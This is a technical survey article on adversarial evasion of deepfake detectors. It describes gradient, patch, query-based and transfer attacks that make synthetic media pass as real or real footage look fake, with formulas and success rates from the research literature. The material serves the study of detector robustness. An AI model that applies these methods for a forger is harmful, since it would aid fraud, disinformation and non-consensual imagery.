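# Adversarial evasion of deepfake detectors

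## How deepfake detectors decide, and what evading one means

A deepfake is an image or video made or altered with a generative model so that it passes for real. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) lists fraud, disinformation and sexual images made without consent among its uses. Deepfake detectors are classifiers that score how likely an image or video is to be synthetic. Many rely on statistical traces that no person would notice. Someone can exploit this by computing an equally unnoticeable change to a fake that pushes the score toward "real". Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and its use against a detector adversarial evasion. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) altered a synthetic portrait so that a detector's score went from 87% fake to 99% real.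 Hussain and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in video detectors in 2021.

### From image to label

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, with three colour values for every pixel. A detector is a function f that turns this list, x, into a single score, f(x). *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors, sets out the usual form. Every value in x lies between 0 and 1, and f(x) is the estimated probability that the image is synthetic. The detector labels the image "fake" if f(x) reaches a threshold τ and "real" if it does not. Evading the detector means getting f(x) below τ. This does not require making the image more authentic, and most traces of synthesis may remain.

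Detectors base their scores on very different cues. Carlini and Farid separate low-level methods, which pick up pixel-level artifacts of the synthesis process, from high-level methods, which use features that are meaningful to a person. High-level cues include blinks, head pose, pulse, and mouth shapes that do not match the spoken word. In *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior*, Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues (2020) combined face recognition with a model of facial expressions and head movements to catch videos that put one person's face on another person's performance.

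Each approach has a weakness. Low-level methods find flaws people can't see, but they tend to do badly on unfamiliar material. High-level cues can become unreliable as generators improve. Recent high-quality face deepfakes can carry a realistic heartbeat, so detectors can no longer rely on a missing pulse to identify a fake. Methods that check a speaker against that person's known mannerisms need a separate model for each individual, which, as Norman and Farid point out, is unlikely to scale.

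*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a low-level detector that recurs in the attack literature. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to separate real photographs from images made by a single generator, ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images while a second learns to tell them from photographs. The training set held 720,000 images, half of them real, in 20 categories such as cats, cars and sofas. The detector worked on crops of 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers randomly blurred some of the training images and compressed some as JPEGs, so that the detector would not depend on traces that such processing destroys.

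They then tested it on ten generators not used in training. They measured average precision, which summarises how well the detector's scores rank fakes above real images; 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The version trained with light blurring and compression scored 99.6 on StyleGAN, a later face and object generator, 84.5 on BigGAN, and only 70.5 on a network that sharpens low-resolution photographs. For most generators, the detector's scores had little relation to how convincing the pictures looked, which suggests that it had learned low-level traces common to this family of generators.

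Many newer detectors use features from a large pretrained model. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text. Without changing CLIP, they used it to reduce each image to 768 numbers, then either trained one linear layer on those numbers or compared each new image with the most similar images already known to be real or fake. On images from unfamiliar kinds of generator, these detectors were 23 to 26 percentage points more accurate than the ProGAN-trained ResNet-50. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) adds experimental evidence that CLIP features are largely independent of low-level traces, which should give some protection against attacks on those traces.

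Detectors built on pretrained models have improved as those models have. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, put a linear layer on DINOv3, a recent vision model, and averaged 94.0% accuracy on four collections of images gathered largely from social media and internet forums. Wang and colleagues' design, retrained on the same data, averaged 57.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the gain to synthetic images in the newer models' pretraining data. When they used a version of DINOv3 pretrained only on satellite pictures, the share of fakes it caught in one collection fell from 89.5% to 12.1%. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because satellite pictures differ from web photographs in many ways besides the absence of fakes.

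Reconstruction-based detectors test how closely an image generator, or part of one, can reproduce an image. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate a compact code and then turn it into pixels with a decoder. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, whose other half, the encoder, turns pixels back into code. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) passes an image through the encoder and then the decoder, and measures how much the result differs from the original. An image that the decoder produced comes back nearly unchanged, while a photograph loses detail, so a low error suggests a fake. To cover several generators, the method tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error. It reached a mean average precision of 0.992 (out of 1) on seven generators without any training.

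However, the method has no ready-made threshold. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, note that reconstruction errors shift from one dataset to another and that the ranges for real and fake images often overlap. They also report that an attacker can evade these detectors by computing a small change that makes a fake harder to reconstruct, so that it passes for a photograph.

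### Error rates, budgets and access

At a given threshold, a detector has a true positive rate, which is the share of fakes it labels fake, and a false positive rate, which is the share of real images it labels fake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Carlini and Farid set their threshold for a false positive rate of 5%, which they call high because synthetic images are rare among the images in circulation. For example, suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes at a 5% false positive rate. It flags 950 fakes and 49,950 real images, so fewer than one in fifty flagged images is fake.

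AUC, also written AUROC, measures how well a detector separates fakes from real images without relying on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a random fake scores as more fake than a random real image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Below 0.5, the real image scores as more fake more often than not, and near 0 this happens for almost every pair. Ordinary noise tends to move the AUC towards 0.5, but a successful attack can push it far below that.

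A detector can have a good AUC or average precision and still have a badly placed threshold. On face-swap images, the detector of Wang and colleagues had 53.5% accuracy with the threshold from its training and 80.7% with the best possible threshold for those images. In practice, accuracy is closer to the first figure, because finding the best threshold requires labelled examples of those fakes.

Attack success rate has no settled definition. Levy and Liebmann (2024), in *Nearly Solved?*, measure the share of correctly detected fakes that the detector labels "real" after an attack. Eddoubi and colleagues use the percentage by which AUC falls, and they perturb real images as well as fakes. Success rates under the two definitions therefore can't be compared directly.

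The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. Digital images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 of the full range, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to eight steps up or down. A small budget does not guarantee an invisible change. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call their own perturbations imperceptible. Their attacked images averaged 0.85 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255 on a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

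Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and weights, and can calculate how the score responds to each pixel value. In a query attack, the attacker gets only scores and learns from them by submitting many altered copies of an image. A transfer attack requires neither weights nor scores. The attacker computes the change to the image on a surrogate, a detector of their own, then applies it to the target, hoping it works there too. Query and transfer attacks are both black-box.

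These categories suit trained classifiers but fit reconstruction-based detectors poorly. As Demchenko and colleagues observe, those detectors use the generator's autoencoder in place of a classifier, and anyone who made a fake with an openly released generator already has a copy of it. The attacker therefore starts with nearly white-box access without obtaining anything from the defender.

### Why tiny changes add up

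*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of why a change of one step in 255 can matter. Suppose the score is linear, meaning that the classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can move every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Each move changes the score very little, but the changes all have the same sign, so they add up. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the score falls by ε × m × n. For a fixed budget ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of values in the image.

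A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker moves each value by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.90. Classifiers commonly convert a score s into a probability using 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 2.94 means "95% fake". The attack lowers that score to −2.96, which means "5% fake".

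Suppose the attacker makes changes of the same size but picks each direction by tossing a coin. Most of the contributions cancel, and the remaining shift typically grows with the square root of the number of values. That square root is about 388, so the shift is around 388 × 0.01 × 1/255, or 0.015, and the image still scores 95% fake. Both altered images stay within the same budget, but the earlier change has nearly 400 times the effect of the random one.

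Real detectors are not linear, so the example shows only the principle. In a deep network, the harmful direction differs from image to image and can change as the attacker alters the image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are still linear enough for the principle to hold, partly because designers choose near-linear components to make training easier.

Eddoubi and colleagues computed perturbations on groups of deepfake detectors and tested them on a detector left out of the group. Averaged over seven such detectors, AUC fell by 64.8% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and by 86.8% at 32/255. Random noise within the same budgets reduced AUC by 9.8% to 15.9%, so most of the damage came from the choice of direction.

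### Evasion, unfamiliar generators and laundering

A detector can label a fake as real even when nobody has attacked it, most often because the fake came from a kind of generator missing from the training data. Ojha and colleagues tested the ProGAN-trained detector on images from two diffusion models and from DALL-E, an early text-to-image system. It labelled about 99% of the real images correctly but caught only 3% to 5% of the fakes. They argue that the network had learned to recognise the fingerprint of GAN images and nothing about photographs, so it labelled everything without that fingerprint as "real", which they call a sink class.

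More training can fix this. The published version of the same detector had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on the diffusion-model images that Eddoubi and colleagues collected. After they retrained it on images of that kind, its AUC was 0.99. They also found that good performance on unaltered images did not make a detector more robust to attack.

Laundering is ordinary processing, such as recompressing or resizing, that weakens the traces of synthesis. It can happen unintentionally when someone posts a picture online. When Wang and colleagues ran their detector on 2,000 real and synthetic faces from a website, resizing the images beforehand cut accuracy from 83.6% to 74.9%. Zhou and colleagues tested detectors on images before and after they were sent through social apps. NPR, a detector built around low-level artifacts, caught 74.9% of fakes before the transfer and 0.2% after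 it, while still classifying nearly every real image as real. The linear layer on DINOv3 fell from 93.0% to 71.2%.

High-level detectors are supposed to hold up better here, but the evidence is mixed. Norman and Farid built one that measures how much a speaker's facial identity drifts over a video, on the theory that face swaps make it drift too much or too little. Shrinking the video to a quarter of its resolution lowered accuracy by only a few points, but reducing the bitrate to 75% of the original lowered it from 96.6% to 71.6%. On an unfamiliar set of deepfakes, accuracy was 48.3%. Retraining on suitable examples raised accuracy to well over 90% on both the reduced-bitrate videos and the unfamiliar deepfakes.

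A forger can also get past a detector by selection, without changing any pixels. As Wang and colleagues point out, someone who needs a single convincing fake can generate many and keep one that the detector happens to classify as real.

Adversarial evasion differs from all of these because someone computes the change from the behaviour of the detector, or of a stand-in, solely to move the score. Tests against blur and compression therefore reveal little about it. Carlini and Farid mainly attacked the detector of Wang and colleagues, which was robust to laundering. They measured its AUC at 0.97 on the original test images and above 0.94 after JPEG compression and blurring.

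## Attacks that use the detector's own weights

Anyone who holds a detector's weights can calculate the gradient of its fake score, which shows how strongly, and in which direction, changing each pixel value would move the score. The gradient changes with the image, so the attacker alters the pixels slightly to lower the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats, reducing the total change whenever it exceeds the allowed limit. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Many of the attacks below are variants of it, differing mainly in what they minimise and which parts of the image they may change.

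### Four attacks on an image detector

Carlini and Farid tried four objectives against the ProGAN-trained detector of Wang and colleagues. One of them looks for the smallest change that works. If x is the fake, δ the perturbation and f the detector's fake score, the attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and the constant c sets how much distortion a lower score is worth. If c is very small, the best solution is to leave the image alone, and it still scores as fake. If c is very large, the image crosses the threshold but changes more than it had to. The attacker looks for a value in between, at which the detector only just labels the image real.

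The first version of this attack failed when Carlini and Farid saved the images. The attack treats pixel values as continuous, and this detector was so sensitive that the calculated changes were much smaller than one step on the 8-bit scale. Saving rounds each value to a whole number, so a value moved from 120 to 120.3 returns to 120, and the perturbation disappears when this happens to nearly every value. They fixed the attack by changing only the lowest-order bit, the last binary digit of a pixel value, which turns 120 into 121 or 121 into 120. These changes survive saving, and the size of the perturbation can be measured by counting the altered pixels. Altering 2% of the pixels, about 1,000 in a 224 by 224 image, made the detector label 71.3% of the fakes as real. Altering 4% raised this to 89.7%.

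A fake treated this way ends up barely on the "real" side of the threshold, and a defender with a slightly stricter threshold would catch it again. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold, or expects it to move, can instead fix the budget and push the score as low as it will go:

minimise f(x + δ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Carlini and Farid's attack, which could change only the lowest bit of each pixel, reduced the detector's AUC to 0.0005. In 1,999 of every 2,000 pairs of one real and one fake image, the detector scored the real image as more likely to be fake, so no threshold would make it reliable.

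Both attacks require a new calculation for each image. Carlini and Farid also computed a single patch that works on any fake. The attacker pastes the same patch onto many fakes and minimises their average score, so that the patch doesn't depend on the details of any one picture. The patch covers 1% of the image, which on a 224 by 224 crop would be a square about 22 pixels wide. It cut the detector's AUC from 0.966 to 0.085. The patch is plainly visible, but a platform that screens uploads automatically has no viewer at that stage to notice it. The attacker needs the weights only once, to compute the patch. After that, anyone can paste it onto a new fake without access to the detector.

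The remaining attack changes the generator's input instead of editing the pixels of a finished picture. A GAN turns a list of numbers into a picture, and Carlini and Farid found a single change to that input that lowers the fake score of the generator's pictures in general. The detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.17. This was the smallest effect of the four attacks, but it still left the detector far worse than guessing. The attack is also the hardest to describe with a perturbation budget, because there is no unaltered original to compare the picture with. A defence that removes added noise may have nothing to remove, because the picture can already evade the detector when it is generated.

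### Making real images look fake

The same method can make the detector classify real photographs as fake. Carlini and Farid found this harder: they had to alter just under 7% of the pixels, compared with 1% to make a typical fake pass as real. This result would fit the sink class that Ojha and colleagues described, since erasing a GAN's fingerprint should be easier than forging one.

Carlini and Farid suspected instead, but did not confirm, that such small changes affect this detector because it relies on traces of JPEG compression. JPEG compression processes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid. If the real training images carried that grid and the synthetic ones did not, the detector might have learned to treat it as a sign of a photograph. A trace that faint would be easy to disturb or imitate.

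Later work makes the suspicion more plausible but doesn't settle it. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) report that most of the real images in Wang and colleagues' dataset were once JPEGs, while the fakes were stored losslessly. They tested the effect of this imbalance on GenImage, another dataset that has it. A ResNet-50 trained on GenImage's Midjourney images correctly classified 80.45% of a set of real portraits stored without compression. Its accuracy on the same portraits rose to 94.84% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Real photographs have no traces of synthesis for compression to erase, so the detector must have been using compression itself as a sign of authenticity. Wang and colleagues' detector may be less prone to this, since they compressed some of their training images at random and also resized the real ones, which disturbs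 the JPEG grid.

The imbalance still causes problems in evaluations. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) cites it as the cause of an odd result on GenImage, where heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve a detector's AUC.

Recent video detectors lack whatever protection made photographs harder to attack in 2020. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse attack, which they call "framing", on genuine political footage. With full access to the detector and a budget of 1/255, they made four of six published detectors flag between 98.6% and 100% of 69 real clips as fake. A test that attacks only fakes would miss this problem, which matters because a politician could cite the detector's verdict to disown an authentic recording.

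### Video, and surviving compression

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, applied the white-box attack to video. Their main targets, XceptionNet and MesoNet, are image classifiers that judge a video frame by frame. A face tracker finds the face in each frame, and the system crops and resizes it before passing it to the classifier, so the attacker's changes have to work after these steps. Hussain and colleagues wrote the resizing and colour scaling as differentiable steps so that they could follow the gradient from the classifier's score back to the original pixels of the face. They then perturbed the cropped face in each frame, pasted it back and reassembled the video.

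For each frame they minimised

max(Z_fake − Z_real, 0)

where the two Z values are the classifier's raw scores for the labels "fake" and "real". The expression reaches zero as soon as "real" catches up with "fake", so the attack doesn't go on distorting a frame that already passes. The budget was 16/255, but the largest change in a frame averaged only 0.004 of the full range for XceptionNet, or about 1/255.

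The evaluation used 70 videos from each of four face-manipulation methods. The success rate is the share of frames in the attacked videos that the detector labels real. This includes any frames the detector would have missed without the attack, but these add little to XceptionNet's rate because its accuracy before the attack was 92% to 98%. On uncompressed video, the success rate was 99.85% for XceptionNet and 98.15% for MesoNet.

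People rarely share uncompressed video, however, and compression discards fine detail, which can include a perturbation of one step in 255. Saving the attacked videos as MJPEG, which compresses each frame as a JPEG, reduced the attack's success rate against XceptionNet to 58.46%. The rate against MesoNet was much higher, at 92.72%. Against XceptionNet, the attack still worked on 95.10% of frames made with NeuralTextures but on only about 43% of face swaps.

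*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation, a method for making perturbations survive changes to an image. It came from research on fooling classifiers with physical objects, which are photographed at unpredictable angles and in unpredictable light, so a perturbation computed for one exact image soon stops working. The attacker chooses a range of transformations the image might go through, samples some at every step, and looks for a perturbation that works on average across them. In the best-known demonstration, an image classifier mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints.

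Hussain and colleagues applied the method to deepfakes. If t is a random transformation, the attacker now solves

minimise the average over t of max(Z_fake(t(x)) − Z_real(t(x)), 0)

Each step of the attack follows the average gradient across copies of the image altered by blurs, random noise, small shifts, or reductions in size followed by enlargement. This favours changes that still lower the fake score after the image has lost some detail. The sampled alterations did not include JPEG or video compression, yet the attack's success rate on MJPEG video rose to 98.23% against XceptionNet and 99.50% against MesoNet.

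Part of this gain came from changing the pixels more. For XceptionNet, the largest pixel change rose on average from 0.004 to 0.013. Athalye and colleagues had noted that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Hussain and colleagues therefore also compared the two attacks at the same distortion. The percentages below are averages over the four manipulation methods.

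| Attack on XceptionNet | Average largest change (full range = 1) | Success, uncompressed | Success, MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.004 | 99.85% | 58.46% |
| Plain, with larger changes | 0.008 | 99.85% | 74.69% |
| Expectation over transformation | 0.008 | 99.91% | 84.96% |
| Expectation over transformation, with larger changes | 0.013 | 99.91% | 98.23% |

Averaging over transformations clearly helps, but the jump from 58% to 98% overstates how much. Doubling the distortion of the plain attack recovered about 16 percentage points by itself. At equal distortion, averaging added about 10 more, and the rest came with a further increase in distortion. UC San Diego's announcement, *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time*, gives the equal-distortion figure of 84.96% for compressed video. It also reports that the team withheld its code to keep it from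 hostile users.

MJPEG is a fairly mild test because it compresses each frame separately. H.264, the usual codec for mp4 files, also compresses across frames by storing what changes from one to the next. Hussain and colleagues saved their more robust videos with H.264 at several strengths, without readjusting the attack. At the strength that the dataset's makers use for low-quality video, XceptionNet still labelled 80.39% of frames real, and MesoNet 90.50%.

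Attacks can also fool a detector that looks at several frames together, even though flicker between separately computed perturbations could make this harder. Hussain and colleagues attacked a detector that examines sequences of seven face crops and had taken third place in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition. It classified 91.74% of unaltered fake sequences correctly. They passed the gradient back through the whole network to all the input frames, and the attack's success rate on uncompressed video was 100%. After MJPEG compression, the rate was 77.67% for the plain attack and 100% with expectation over transformation.

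The attacks had to change the picture much more than they did against XceptionNet, by an average of 0.037 for the plain attack and 0.059 for the robust one. The second figure is about 15/255, close to the limit the researchers had set. Some of the difference may come from the videos, which belonged to another dataset, but the detector did force the attacker to make larger changes.

### Whether newer designs escape

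These experiments used convolutional networks from 2020 or earlier. Detectors built on CLIP depend less on low-level traces, but an attacker with the weights can use the gradient to target whatever features the detector uses.

In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) ran PGD at 8/255 against detectors built on three pretrained models. They measured success as the share of correctly classified images whose label the attack reversed. The success rate was 100% for the detectors built on CLIP and on Swin, another vision model, and the AUC of both dropped to 0.00. For the detector built on DINOv2, the success rate was 62% and the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.32, which is worse than chance. The researchers think DINOv2's training gives it more stable features and smoother gradients, but they did not test this explanation. They also ran PGD for relatively few steps, so 62%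 is better read as a minimum.

Cakiroglu and colleagues found recent video detectors no more robust. On a general benchmark, STREAM, a detector that reads the compressed video stream, caught 93.0% of unaltered fakes, and one using Ojha and colleagues' CLIP design caught 77.6%. After changes of at most 2/255 to pixel values, neither caught any. On the political clips, the median fake needed a change of only 0.08 of a pixel step to evade STREAM, which is less than a video file can store. Carlini and Farid had the same problem in 2020, when saving erased their first perturbations. In the STREAM experiments, 74% of the successful evasions still worked after H.264 re-encoding at default quality, although converting the clips to a smaller size undid more of them.

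Reconstruction-based detectors seemed more likely to resist these attacks, because some of them have no trained classifier to attack. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, April 2026) tested AEROBLADE and two detectors that use the diffusion model itself, DIRE and LaRE². DIRE runs an image backwards through the model until it becomes noise, regenerates it, and trains a classifier on the difference. LaRE² adds noise to the image's compact code and measures how accurately the diffusion model can predict that noise.

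DIRE is difficult to attack in practice because calculating the gradient through every step of the diffusion process normally requires keeping all the intermediate results in memory. Jiang and colleagues treated the process as a differential equation and solved a companion equation backwards to get the gradient, which uses the same amount of memory however many steps there are.

They prepared each detector for four generators and tested the resulting twelve versions on 5,000 real and 5,000 synthetic images each. The attack aimed to make the detectors classify fakes as real and real images as fake. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it reduced accuracy to nearly 0% in every case. Random noise within the same budget reduced accuracy far less. On images from the generator FLUX, DIRE's accuracy stayed at about 85% and LaRE²'s at about 75%. With an attack budget of only 1/255, AEROBLADE still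 classified about 20% of the images correctly, while DIRE's accuracy collapsed almost as soon as the attack began.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal. Reconstruction errors are small, so even a small perturbation can outweigh them. For DIRE, the attack changed the error pattern by about 90% of its original size on average. AEROBLADE has a further weakness. Its error has no upper limit, so an attacker trying to evade detection can always make a fake harder to reconstruct. Moving a real image towards "fake" is more limited, because the error can't go below zero.

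Demchenko and colleagues built their August 2026 attacks on that last point. They never calculate a detector's verdict. With E for the autoencoder's encoder and D for its decoder, one attack moves the image's compact code as far as possible from where it was, and the other increases the reconstruction error directly:

maximise ‖E(x) − E(x + δ)‖

maximise LPIPS(x + δ, D(E(x + δ)))

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two images look, and AEROBLADE also uses it. The researchers evaluated AEROBLADE and two successors, HFI and RDD, which correct the error for plain backgrounds by comparing the image with blurred or rotated copies of itself. They used 100 real images and 300 synthetic ones from three recent generators, and perturbed only the synthetic ones. The AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, though RDD withstood slightly larger perturbations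 than the others. The sample is small, but the result agrees with that of Jiang and colleagues, who used a different attack and far more images.

Raising the reconstruction error directly was more effective than attacking the compact code, but it changed the image more visibly. At 3/255, it produced an LPIPS distance of about 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the attack on the compact code. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors recover slightly, but heavier compression did not, because it also made them worse at recognising unattacked fakes.

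Besides the reconstruction error, the full version of RDD measures how well a diffusion model can clean up the image's compact code, and this score did resist attack. On 100 Midjourney images, it became more informative as the perturbation grew, apparently because the attack pushed the images away from anything the model could handle. The score noticeably weakened the attack on the compact code but did much less against the direct attack. Neither attack took the score into account, but an attacker could presumably add it to the objective, since the diffusion model is public.

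## Attacks on a detector the attacker cannot inspect

A platform that runs its own detector can keep the weights secret, so an attacker cannot compute the gradient that white-box attacks use. The attacker can still estimate that gradient by querying the detector, or use the gradient of a surrogate model to build the attack and then transfer it to the platform's detector.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

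Hussain and colleagues also attacked their video detectors without using the weights. They assumed that the attacker knows how the system finds and crops faces, and can submit frames and see the probability that the classifier gives each label. They estimated gradients with natural evolution strategies, a method that changes every pixel value at once in random directions. Changing one value at a time and noting the effect on the score would be simpler, but a single gradient for a 224 by 224 image would then take more than 150,000 queries.

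The attacker generates a pattern of random noise, u, and submits two copies of the frame, one with a little of the noise added and one with the same amount subtracted. After doing this with many patterns, the attacker estimates the gradient as

average over u of [F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] × u / (2σ)

where F is the probability of "real" and σ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose adding one pattern gives a probability of 0.120 and subtracting it gives 0.100. That pattern enters the average with a weight proportional to 0.020. If another pattern gives 0.100 when added and 0.105 when subtracted, it counts in reverse, and a quarter as much. Most of any one pattern has nothing to do with the score, but the irrelevant parts tend to cancel in the average while the useful parts add up. The attacker moves the frame a small step in the estimated direction and repeats the process until the classifier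 labels it real or the steps run out.

To make the attack survive compression, Hussain and colleagues randomly altered the noisy copies before submitting them to the detector, a technique called expectation over transformation. They again measured success as the share of frames that the detector labeled real.

| Detector | Query attack | Average largest change (full range = 1) | Success, uncompressed | Success, MJPEG |
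|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | Plain | 0.045 | 94.73% | 63.69% |
| XceptionNet | Compression-resistant | 0.047 | 96.19% | 83.94% |
| MesoNet | Plain | 0.063 | 85.92% | 78.18% |
| MesoNet | Compression-resistant | 0.053 | 86.43% | 78.33% |
| Seven-frame detector | Plain | 0.061 | 87.99% | 24.43% |
| Seven-frame detector | Compression-resistant | 0.062 | 88.21% | 51.02% |

On uncompressed video, the attack on XceptionNet did nearly as well as the white-box attack, but the largest change in a frame was about eleven times as big on average. Against the other two detectors, the changes were mostly close to the limit of 16/255, or 0.063. A plausible reason is that a noisy estimate leads the attack to change many pixels in ways that don't help fool the detector.

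Compression weakened the plain attack most on the seven-frame detector. The compression-resistant version doubled the success rate there, and on XceptionNet it raised the rate for one type of face swap from 23.50% to 63.26%. It made almost no difference on MesoNet.

The plain attack needed 985 queries per frame on average, and the compression-resistant one needed 2,153. A 10-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, so altering all of them would take about 295,500 or 645,900 queries. At one query a second, that is roughly three and a half or seven and a half days. A still image takes only as many queries as one frame, which makes it a more realistic target. *TIGA* (2026), a comparison of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, limits each query attack to 1,000 queries.

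The method also needs precise scores. Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, point out that a service can stop it by limiting queries and withholding the scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists truncating the scores or adding noise to them as easy countermeasures. Some query attacks need only the label and search for the point where it flips, but *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes these as generally weaker. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, consider both kinds often infeasible in practice because of the number of queries they need.

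A much easier attack is to try different fakes until one passes. Carlini and Farid observe that if a site catches 90% of synthetic profile photos, an attacker needs ten uploads on average.

### Attacks computed on a surrogate

Carlini and Farid also tested a transfer attack, again targeting the ResNet-50 of Wang and colleagues. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, as a surrogate, using ProGAN images and the photographs ProGAN had learned from. The surrogate was a worse detector than the target, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.96. They altered fakes by at most 1/255 per pixel value to fool the surrogate, which cut its AUC to 0.003. The same images cut the target's AUC to 0.22.

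The surrogate was weaker than the target but fairly similar to it. Both were residual networks trained on ProGAN images. If the target relied on traces of JPEG compression, as Carlini and Farid suspected, a surrogate trained on similar data could easily have learned to rely on them too.

Neekhara and colleagues tested attacks on four detectors from three of the top entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, each built independently by a different team. Three of the detectors were based on versions of the network EfficientNet and one on XceptionNet. The teams used different software to find and crop faces, so a perturbation computed for one system could be shifted or rescaled by the time it reached another's classifier. The researchers altered 100 fake and 100 real videos, and counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct label from fake to real or from real to fake.

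Every attack worked on the detector used to compute it. On the other three detectors, success ranged from 12% to 94% and averaged 38% across the twelve pairings. Adding random shifts, resizing and noise during the computation raised that average to 61%. The largest change per frame also grew, on average from 0.0077 to 0.0135 of the full range, so larger perturbations may explain part of the gain.

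An EfficientNet-B7 from the team NTech-Lab, which took the largest changes to fool in the plain attack, made the best surrogate. Attacks computed on it reversed 94% of the labels given by another team's EfficientNet-B7, while attacks in the opposite direction reversed 59.5%. The size of the changes alone doesn't explain this, because in the improved version of the attack, changes computed on XceptionNet were as large as those computed on NTech-Lab's detector. Even so, the attacks computed on XceptionNet succeeded against other detectors on at most 49% of videos, while those computed on NTech-Lab's detector succeeded on at least 72%.

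Neekhara and colleagues also computed fixed patterns that anyone could add to every frame of any video, one to make fakes look real and one to make real videos look fake. The patterns computed on NTech-Lab's detector reversed between 75% and 94.5% of the other detectors' labels. However, the patterns used a budget of 40/255, which made the noise easier to see.

### Crossing between families

Eddoubi and colleagues found that attacks computed on a single surrogate detector worked much better on similar detectors than on different ones. They computed attacks on each of seven image detectors and tested them on the other six. For every surrogate, at least one target was almost unaffected. At a budget of 16/255, an attack on Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector reduced the AUC of two other CLIP-based detectors to 0.03 and 0.06, but the retrained detector of Wang and colleagues, a convolutional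 network, still had an AUC of 0.93. An attack computed on that network cut the AUC of a modified version of it to 0.06 but left Ojha and colleagues' detector at 0.84.

An attacker who doesn't know the target detector's family can use several surrogates at once and look for a single perturbation that works on average across them. When Eddoubi and colleagues used six of their seven detectors as surrogates, the AUC of the seventh fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, depending on which detector they held out.

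An attack computed on one close relative of the target can work better than an attack computed on several detectors. Wang and colleagues' detector fell to 0.26 under the six-detector attack and to 0.01 under an attack computed only on its modified version. The six-detector test was also easier than attacking an unfamiliar design, because three of the seven detectors used CLIP and the held-out detector therefore tended to have a relative among the other six.

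For a harder test, the researchers used all seven as surrogates and attacked five detectors that other groups had trained independently. The results varied widely:

| Independent detector | AUC before attack | AUC after attack (16/255) |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |

All these figures come from perturbing both the real and the fake images, and the researchers don't call the changes imperceptible. Perturbing both should lower AUC more than a forger could by altering only fakes, because it also moves the real images' scores towards "fake".

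The perturbations were not designed to survive processing. When Eddoubi and colleagues applied moderate JPEG compression to the images from the six-detector attacks, the three CLIP-based detectors recovered about 29% to 48% of the AUC they had lost, while the other four recovered almost none.

In a small test on 50 pairs of original and attacked synthetic images, the commercial detector Sightengine labelled 66% of the originals as fake and none of the attacked versions. Hive, another commercial detector, labelled 60% of the originals as fake and 44% of the attacked versions.

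Attacks on reconstruction-based detectors seem to transfer more easily. Demchenko and colleagues computed perturbations on one image generator's autoencoder and tested them against detectors that used the autoencoders of two others. The attacks remained effective in every combination, so an attacker doesn't need to know which autoencoder the defender uses.

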